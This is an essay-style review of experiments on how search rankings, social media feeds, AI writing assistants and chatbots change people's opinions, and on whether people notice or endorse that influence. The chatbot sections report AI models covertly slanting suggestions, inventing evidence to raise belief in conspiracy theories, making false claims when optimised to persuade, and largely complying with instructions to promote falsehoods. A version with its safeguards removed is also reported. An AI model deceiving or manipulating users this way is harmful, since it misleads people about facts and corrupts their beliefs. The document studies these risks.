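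## Experiments on feeds and search rankings

Researchers have studied search results and social media feeds in much the same way as the row of stockings, by giving randomly chosen groups different rankings and comparing their opinions afterwards. Such experiments are good at measuring changes in opinion, but few also measure awareness, and none of those below reports a test of informed endorsement.

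### Biased search results

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Robertson reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. They built a mock search engine called Kadoodle. According to Smithsonian Magazine, more than 2,000 Americans used it to decide how they would vote in Australia's 2010 election, which Epstein and Robertson chose because it was unfamiliar to participants and so would reduce bias. Everyone saw the same 30 web pages, but in some groups a single candidate dominated the top results. Epstein and Robertson ran a similar experiment with more than 2,000 real undecided voters before India's 2014 election.

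The rankings moved people towards the favoured candidate. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, put the shift at up to 80 per cent in some demographic groups. This figure is the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the favoured side, not the percentage of all participants who changed their minds. In Epstein and Li's own experiment on artificial intelligence, 124 of 246 people chose the favoured side before searching and 155 chose it afterwards. That is an increase of 25 per cent, but the favoured side's share rose by 13 percentage points, from 50 to 63 per cent.

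Epstein and Li tried to replicate the effect on subjects other than elections. They recruited 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about AI, fracking, or whether people are born gay. Each participant had up to 15 minutes to search real web pages, in a ranking that favoured one side, favoured the other, or was mixed. Support for the favoured side rose by 25.0 per cent on AI, 30.9 per cent on fracking and 17.8 per cent on whether people are born gay. Comparing the randomly assigned groups directly shows the effect more clearly. On a scale from −5 (against AI) to 5 (in favour), the average opinion after searching was 0.18 with the anti-AI ranking, 1.03 with the mixed one and 1.99 with the pro-AI one.

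*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) was an earlier replication with 3,600 people in 39 countries. It produced a shift of 39.0 per cent and tested ways of reducing the effect, such as warnings. Epstein took part in both replications, so they are not independent checks.

Unlike most later work on feeds, these experiments also measured whether participants noticed the bias. In the largest American experiment of 2015, only 8.6 per cent did, and they shifted further on average than the rest. The Daily Dot quotes Epstein and Robertson's explanation that people trust search rankings so much that they take the bias as a sign that the favoured candidate is better. But participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, and those who did may have shifted further because they read more of the one-sided results.

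In Epstein and Li's AI experiment, 38.2 per cent of participants noticed the bias, which Epstein and Li say is normal when researchers do nothing to disguise it. They asked participants whether anything about the experiment had bothered them and looked for mentions of bias in the answers, because asking about bias directly would have been leading and inflated the numbers. As The Daily Dot points out about the 2015 experiments, indirect questions may miss people who noticed. Someone who expects search results to be slanted might see the bias and not be bothered by it.

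Participants answered right after searching, and The Daily Dot also suggests that their opinions may have returned to normal within a few hours. They had no other sources during the search, unlike voters in a real campaign, who also hear from friends and newspapers. However, real campaigns last for months, and *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause larger and larger shifts.

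A decade later, search engines often place an AI-written answer above the links, so the size of the original effect may not carry over. The experiments also don't show how the rankings influenced people. They may have read the top pages and found the arguments convincing, in which case they responded to incomplete evidence. Or they may have taken a high position as a sign of quality, a misleading signal that a description of the ranking rule could have corrected.

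### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

Feeds are harder to study because only the companies can change them directly. In the autumn of 2020, Meta worked with academics on a set of experiments around the American presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which randomly chosen users had chronological feeds instead of the usual algorithmic ones for three months. The Facebook part involved about 23,000 people, all of whom had consented.

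Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The results do not show what participants noticed or would have endorsed.

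Other experiments in the project had similar results. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reducing what people saw from politically like-minded sources did not change their attitudes. Removing reshared posts did not reduce polarisation, but Reason (2023) reports that it did reduce political knowledge.

Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged this comparison in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the time of the trial, to limit false claims about voter fraud, so the comparison group did not see the ordinary feed. Using separate data from Meta, they found that the share of news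 views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent while the changes could have been in force. They concluded that the changes may explain a considerable part of the gap between the two feeds.

The two percentages are not directly comparable. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with two or more reports as untrustworthy. The periods also overlap only partly. Still, the criticism limits what the trial can show about attitudes, because it compared chronological feeds with an unusually cautious algorithm. The public still does not know exactly when Meta made most of the changes or what each one did, so opacity hampered researchers as well as users.

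### Turning the algorithm on at X

The Meta trial removed an algorithm from people who had already used it, perhaps for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested introducing one in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers needed no help from the company. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of the final sample of 4,965 people had used the chronological feed before the experiment. About 85 per cent of the sample said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

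The table shows how much switching feeds changed people's answers and the accounts they followed, compared with people who kept their old feed. Figures are in percentage points, and the first column includes 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
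| Has no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching it on shifted opinion to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. The algorithm had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

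To find out why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects, the researchers collected the first 100 posts from both feeds for several hundred participants. The algorithmic feed contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept the accounts they already followed, so they still saw posts by many of the same authors, but in chronological order. If this explanation is right, the Meta trial might have found no effect on attitudes even if the algorithm had influenced people earlier.

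Another possible explanation is that people who used the chronological feed before the experiment had actively chosen it, since the algorithmic one was the default. They may want more control over what they read, or react differently to the same posts. The difference in results remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they accept that they cannot rule out differences in personality. A lack of participants does not explain the difference, because the group that started on the algorithmic feed was about three times as large as the other.

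The results apply to X in 2023, and its ranking system has changed a great deal since. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare parties reliably.

Participants knew which feed they were using, so they knew that software was selecting posts. They may not have known that it favoured conservatives and pushed news organisations down, and Gauthier and colleagues report no measure of whether anyone noticed this slant. Labelling the feed only as "algorithmic" evidently did not prevent the shift, but no group had the same feed without the label, so we can't tell whether the label reduced the shift.

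The new follows also make it harder to say whose opinions these were. Suppose the algorithm shows the voter a landlord's account, and she likes his posts and follows him. A month later, she reads his posts because she chose to. She found him through the algorithm, much as she might have met him through a mutual friend, but she may have forgotten this. Her choice to follow him makes his later influence more her own only if she had some idea of the alternatives at the time.

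### Moving hostile posts up or down

The X experiment changed the whole ranking system at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of one type of post, hostile political ones. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A political post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four.

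In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the experiment. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then spent seven days moving hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and adding more to the feeds of another. Each group had its own comparison group. This cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent in the first group and raised it by 23 per cent in the second.

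Participants then rated their feelings towards people in the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American society. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they used the feed, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

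An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from politically interested users at the height of a campaign. The expert also thought the results helped to explain the earlier mixed evidence, because changing the ideological balance of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of hostility has a measurable effect. That would also fit the X experiment, in which the ideological balance changed but hostility between the parties did not.

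Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants whether they had noticed any impact on their experience of X. About 74 per cent said they had not, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. This is good evidence that few people detected the reranking, but it does not show that they were unaware of the posts' influence on them. A participant who felt angry after reading an insulting post would usually know that the post had made her angry, but she could not see that the researchers' software had inserted it into her feed.

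The experiment also measured a change in feeling rather than belief. Someone who feels colder towards the other party may trust its arguments less, but the experiment did not test this. A 2026 study suggests that simple changes in how a feed sorts posts can increase agreement and factual understanding among users, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Ranking may therefore affect what people believe as well as how they feel about each other.

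### A single session of slanted videos

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues tested the claim that YouTube's recommendations make people more extreme. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more from recommendations. After each video, one group saw three recommendations on that video's side of the issue and one on the opposing side, while a second group saw two of each. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and participants answered questions roughly a week before the session and immediately after it. A fourth experiment showed people fixed sequences of videos, some of which became steadily more extreme. The four experiments had 8,883 participants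 in total.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most comparisons showed no significant effect. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives shifted by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05. The increasingly extreme sequences in the fourth experiment had no detectable effect.

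This is strong evidence that one session of slanted recommendations does not radicalise most viewers. Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is a long exposure for such research, since the median in comparable experiments in the same journal was 101 seconds. But the difference between the groups was mild. Each person made four choices, so a change of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to half a video or less per person. For moderates, the slant of the first video affected opinions more than the slant of the recommendations did.

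A bigger contrast can produce a much bigger effect. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (2024), groups saw videos ordered to favour either Scott Morrison or Bill Shorten, two Australian politicians. The number of people who preferred the favoured candidate rose by 51.5 per cent, and two groups that had started almost level ended about 4 points apart on an 11-point scale. Choosing between two politicians also differs from changing one's opinion on gun control, on which many Americans already have firm views.

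Liu and colleagues came close to measuring awareness in a separate test that asked people to guess a video's political leaning from the recommendation page. People did better than chance, but the language model GPT-4V did better than they did, getting 84 per cent right. Much of the slant was therefore visible on the screen without people recognising it. However, the test covered single videos, not the balance of a whole set of recommendations.

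### What an unchanged opinion can hide

Small or null average effects would settle the question only if autonomy depended solely on which opinion a person ends up with. Suppose the voter already opposed rent control because she thought landlords would stop doing repairs. After two weeks with her feed, she has forgotten about repairs and opposes it because she thinks builders will leave. A survey would record the same opinion, but her reason for it has changed, and software helped select the new one. The change would matter if a good study then showed that builders had stayed, because she would have forgotten the reason that could still support her view.

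In the Meta project, people who saw no reshared posts knew less about politics at the end, although their measured polarisation did not fall. They may have held the same positions with less information. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they looked at individual questions, as a reviewer had suggested. The slanted recommendations seemed to affect how conservatives understood the minimum wage, though this analysis was exploratory. Almost 90 per cent of participants in their fourth experiment said they had learned something new, but the type of sequence did not affect how much they reported learning.

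An average can also hide individual changes. If a feed moved half its users 8 points towards rent control and the other half 8 points away, the average effect would be zero. Measures of polarisation would detect this if each half moved towards the side it already favoured, but not if the directions were unrelated to people's earlier views. Most of these experiments were also too small to detect an effect on a small, vulnerable group.

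Results also depend on which attitudes researchers measure. The University of St.Gallen's account of the X experiment suggests that opinions about current issues shift more quickly than deeper political identities. A null effect on partisanship after seven weeks is therefore weak evidence about whether the voter changed her mind about rent control.

The hardest limitation to overcome is the trials' short length. The longest lasted three months, while many people have used the same platforms for years. Researchers can't easily remove the algorithm's earlier influence by turning it off, because people keep the accounts they already followed. Their friends also still have algorithmic feeds and pass on what they find there. Liu and colleagues add that producers respond to incentives, so a recommendation system may influence which videos people make. An experiment that changes only some users'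 recommendations cannot detect this effect, because everyone in it chooses from the same supply of videos.

These gaps mean there could be a hidden effect, but they are not evidence of one. Someone may keep her opinion through months of slanted posts because she considered them and found them weak, as we would hope an autonomous person would.

### What a changed opinion can mean

A shift in opinion does not show lost autonomy either. Some participants in the X experiment may have met new arguments or facts and found them convincing. If so, they did what reasons-responsiveness requires. A reader who switched from a liberal newspaper to a conservative one might also change her views, and few people would deny that the new views were her own.

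The less favourable interpretation is that participants mistook a slanted selection for a fair one, like the trusting reader of the five reports on rent caps. This is plausible because posts from news organisations dropped sharply, so participants may have missed reports that would have corrected what activists told them. But the measured shift fits both interpretations, and which one is right may vary between participants.

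The Piccardi experiment poses another problem for the view that covert influence always undermines autonomy. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer towards their opponents without noticing why. Most people would welcome that change, but it was as covert as the change in the other direction, so a critic who objects only to the colder feelings is objecting to hostility rather than opacity. There is also no obvious natural feed from which to measure distortion, because X's usual ranking reflects its designers' choices and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often.

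Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what a system selected, which outside audits can show. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with automated accounts to measure the political balance of TikTok's feed. Automated accounts have no beliefs to change, so these audits measure only exposure. But a test of informed endorsement would need to give people this kind of information.

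Gauthier and colleagues had similar information about X, which they could have used to run such a test on both groups at the end of the trial, showing everyone some of the news reports that the algorithm had pushed down. If the 7.4-point gap in views of Zelensky had then closed, this would have suggested that many of the new opinions depended on not knowing about the selection or on not having seen the reports. To tell which, the researchers would have needed another group that received the reports without any explanation of the ranking.

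## Experiments on chatbots and AI writing assistants

Researchers can study chatbots without a platform's cooperation, because they can control much of what a language model writes by instructing it. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe three main ways AI could make a society worse at forming accurate beliefs. It can persuade and manipulate people, tempt them to let it think for them, and narrow the range of ideas as they pass back and forth between humans and machines. Experiments on beliefs have mostly tested persuasion.

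Some experiments use a covert design, in which users do not know that the system leans one way, while others use an open design, in which the system visibly argues for a position. If a system's influence depends on secrecy, it should change people's views much less once they can see what it is doing.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used an editor that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. For one group, the software prompted the language model, GPT-3, to explain why social media is good, and for another, why it is bad. Participants were not told about these prompts.

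Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their writing. In a survey after the task, their opinions had also shifted by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to roughly the 58th percentile. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group.

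Only 10 per cent of participants whose opinion the assistant supported noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose opinion it contradicted. Yet the participants it contradicted were less likely to think it had affected their argument (about 20 per cent, against 34 per cent of those it agreed with). People can evidently notice a slant without recognising, or admitting, that it influenced them.

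Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the suggestions worked only by supplying arguments. Good arguments should persuade people gradually, but participants leaned towards the assistant's side from their first sentence. People without firm views may instead infer what they think from what they write. This would resemble the Lund experiments, in which people adopted political opinions after reading them out as their own.

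At the end, the researchers also asked participants what they had thought before they started. These recollections differed between the randomly assigned groups by about 14 per cent of a standard deviation, so some people seem to have misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to the assistant's. The effect is small, but one would expect it if people mistook the assistant's wording for what they had meant all along.

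### Warnings and debriefings

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by members of the same team, which Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. Another group read the model's arguments as a list and then wrote without help. The suggestions moved opinions further than the list did, so the content of the arguments cannot explain the whole effect.

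Opinions shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale. About 30 per cent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is less secure than the others, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest in other ways.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, again moved opinions towards the side its suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not shift. Roughly three-quarters of participants with an assistant called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

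The researchers warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others about it right afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. These groups come close to the comparison needed to isolate the effect of opacity, because if secrecy had caused the shift, the warning should have made it smaller.

What we can conclude from this result depends on the wording of the warning, which news reports describe differently. Science News likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would give people very little information. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, recalls telling participants "that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". Even from that warning, participants could not learn how much the tool had changed their views. Most denied that it had influenced them at all, so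 they would have seen no need to correct for it.

The debriefing was also a rough test of informed endorsement, since people learned about the bias and kept their shifted opinions. But nobody showed them the arguments the assistant had left out. Some may have reconsidered and still agreed with what they had written, while others may have assumed that the bias had affected only other people. Only the first group would be endorsing their opinions knowing at least part of how they arose.

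### Chatbots with a hidden political slant

Unlike a writing assistant, which interrupts people, a chatbot answers questions they have chosen to ask. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They also played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and consulted the chatbot about their plan.

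Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5 points. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. On the obscure topics, the slanted chatbots shifted opinions significantly in five of eight comparisons with the neutral one. The neutral chatbot had itself moved both parties in a liberal direction on the topics that liberals usually support, so the liberal chatbot had little room to move them further.

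When asked directly, 54 per cent of participants with a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. People guessing at random would have been right about half the time, so this is weak evidence that they were more aware of bias than participants in the writing experiments. Those who recognised the bias shifted about as much as those who did not. Fisher and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias.

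All three chatbots used similar persuasive techniques and differed mainly in what they talked about. The conservative one emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized equality and vulnerable residents. Each of these is a genuine reason to spend money on something, so a participant could have agreed with every sentence and still have chosen a different budget because of which reasons the chatbot raised. Similarly, the voter's view of rent control may depend on whether her chatbot mentions builders or elderly tenants.

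Fisher and colleagues revealed the slant at the end and let participants withdraw from the study. None did, but they had no chance to revise their budgets.

### Sponsored recommendations

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) took all three measurements, though for choices rather than beliefs. They let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which the software had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

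Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books the system had promoted. They could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Then the researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
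| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. The choice of sponsored books fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent with a warning and labels, but the drop was not statistically significant. Concealment made the chatbot harder to detect but also less persuasive, presumably because a model that has to be subtle cannot push the sponsored books as hard.

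Between 30 and 39 per cent of participants kept their book at first, so a fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of those participants changed their minds. The rest stood by their choice when they knew about the sponsorship. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so the exposure of a secret does not seem to explain it. Salvi and colleagues see it as a reaction against manipulation.

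A choice of novel is also easy to endorse after learning that the recommendation was sponsored. The sponsored titles were chosen at random, so learning about the sponsorship removed one reason to trust the recommendation but gave no reason to think the book was bad. A voter who learned that a landlords' association had sponsored her chatbot's answer would have more to reconsider, because the association would have a stake in the vote and would have chosen the answer's claims to serve that interest.

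### Open argument about conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. The chatbot responded to the evidence each person gave, and their belief fell by about a fifth on average. The effect remained two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence would hardly change them.

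*Just the Facts*, a follow-up from November 2026, tested what produces the effect. It reports that the dialogues worked about as well when the researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade, framed the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Of the changes tested, only telling the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments weakened the effect substantially. People therefore seem to respond to the content, whatever they know about the chatbot's purpose.

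The effect does not depend on special trust in machines either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when participants thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment that presented Claude Sonnet 4.0 to some people as an AI and to others as a human. It concludes that such chatbots succeed despite their reputation as AI.

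In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's evidence is more persuasive when it supports the truth. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The researchers allowed the models to lie, except in the version limited to accurate claims.

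| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
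| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Most models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as easily as they could lower it. But GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Participants could see which side the chatbot took, but they did not know that it was allowed to invent evidence. In the first experiment, they rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as no more biased than the one that debunked them, and rated its arguments as stronger and more informative.

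Costello and colleagues then told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour had risen from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. When the researchers also corrected claims after conversations that had debunked a theory, the debunking effect persisted.

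This is the best evidence so far on informed endorsement of beliefs. On average, people gave up beliefs that a deceptive chatbot had led them to but kept those they had formed with a mostly accurate one. But the correction was a conversation with a persuasive AI that supplied new arguments, so it could have lowered belief even if people had learned nothing about the first chatbot.

People were also more reserved about the new beliefs than their ratings suggested. In the experiment with the four newest models, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post in favour of the theory by about 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude and Grok raised it by less than 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, although both had moved private belief by more than 20 points.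 People may not have fully endorsed the new belief, or they may have feared looking foolish.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, spent about nine minutes talking with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. On average, their ratings ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than those of a control group. For GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

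Many people fear that chatbots will persuade by tailoring arguments to the individual, but giving the models personal information added less than half a point. Model size mattered more, at about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Instructions and later training could have larger effects, though often at a cost in accuracy:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
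|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, not just to persuade | +2.3 points | −16 points for GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with other instructions |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The common factor was the number of checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate in fact-checks. But in the most persuasive combination of settings, the models made 22 claims per conversation and got about 30 per cent of them wrong.

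The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more convincing. A model pushed to produce many facts probably runs out of true ones and starts producing false ones. A developer who rewards a chatbot for persuading people could therefore make it less truthful without telling it to lie.

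In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared them with human persuaders. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent eight paid hours preparing. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

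When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with the AI therefore had a small but lasting effect. These effects may add up in people who consult chatbots every week, but the experiments did not test that.

### Covert and open designs compared

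Hiding the slant does not obviously increase belief change, the first measure. A shift of almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 12 per cent of the scale's length, close to the 9 to 14 points by which political chatbots moved people on a scale from 0 to 100. This comparison is rough because the topics, participants and tasks differed. Direct comparisons within one experiment support the same conclusion, since warnings, labels and disclosure of the AI's aim all left most of the effect in place.

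It is unknown whether the effects of covert suggestions last. The co-writing studies and Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only on the day of the experiment, whereas the studies of open influence followed people for up to ten months. People may soon lose an opinion they picked up from text they typed themselves, or they may keep it because they think of it as their own.

Users of a slanted writing assistant mostly missed the slant. When a chatbot argues openly for a position, users can see which side it takes, but they still can't tell which of its claims are false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

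The results on informed endorsement depend on what people learned. Telling them that a writing assistant was biased had no measurable effect, while telling them which books were sponsored changed a few decisions. Telling them that a chatbot had deceived them, and rebutting its false claims one by one, reversed its whole effect. Facts about the evidence seem to matter more than facts about the system. To confirm this, researchers would have to vary the two separately, for example by giving half of the people who had talked to a deceptive chatbot only the rebuttals and telling the other half only about the deception.

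### Evidence that the user cannot check

People in these experiments were persuaded far less when the chatbot offered no facts. Someone who changes her mind because of stated evidence seems to do what an autonomous person should, since she can examine the reasons. But participants could not tell true claims from false ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

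Suppose a chatbot gives the voter 37 claims about rent control in 14 minutes, the typical length of these conversations. She would have less than 23 seconds to check each one, even if she did nothing else. Suppose she bases her opinion on five of them, and each has an 81 per cent chance of being accurate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are accurate is 0.81⁵, or about 35 per cent.

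Denying that her opinion is her own for this reason would set a demanding standard. She could not check five figures in a newspaper on the spot either, and a juror who believes a skilful liar still reaches his own verdict. Reasons-responsiveness does not require people to detect every falsehood unaided. Most of Costello and colleagues' participants changed their minds when they heard the corrections, so they could still govern their beliefs, even though those beliefs had been badly grounded.

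The answer is less reassuring if people are persuaded by the number of claims rather than their content. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations of why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add some support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. In both cases, people respond to reasons. But they may also take the number of arguments itself as a sign of a strong case. That is a sensible rule of thumb with a human opponent, since someone who can cite 37 facts has usually studied the subject. It fails with a machine that can produce 37 facts for either side within seconds, just as a high position in a feed misleads readers who take it as a sign of importance. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

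Checking every claim would not solve the problem. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points even when it had to be accurate. It did so by picking out suggestive facts and omitting the context, which some researchers call paltering. Like the reader who sees five genuine reports out of ten, the user can find that every claim is true and still reach the wrong conclusion because of what is missing. It would help her most to ask for the best evidence on the other side.

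People's responses to learning an AI's aim can be hard to interpret. When they continue to accept good evidence after learning that a chatbot wants to persuade them, as in *Just the Facts*, they behave sensibly, because the chatbot's aim doesn't make a fact less true or relevant. But they should become more cautious if they learn that the chatbot may invent facts and they cannot check them. An informative experiment would tell people before the conversation that the chatbot is allowed to lie. If it still persuaded them as much as it would have without the disclosure, they would be failing to use higher-order evidence about its reliability.

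For now, users depend mainly on developers for protection. Given the same instruction to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, while Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97 per cent of conversations. Developers have since replaced both models, and a user cannot tell from a fluent page of facts which kind of model wrote it. Opacity itself does some harm here, because knowing the kind of model would change how much trust the evidence deserves. A published test of how often a model makes false claims when told to persuade would provide that information.

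## Experiments and laws that make the systems more open

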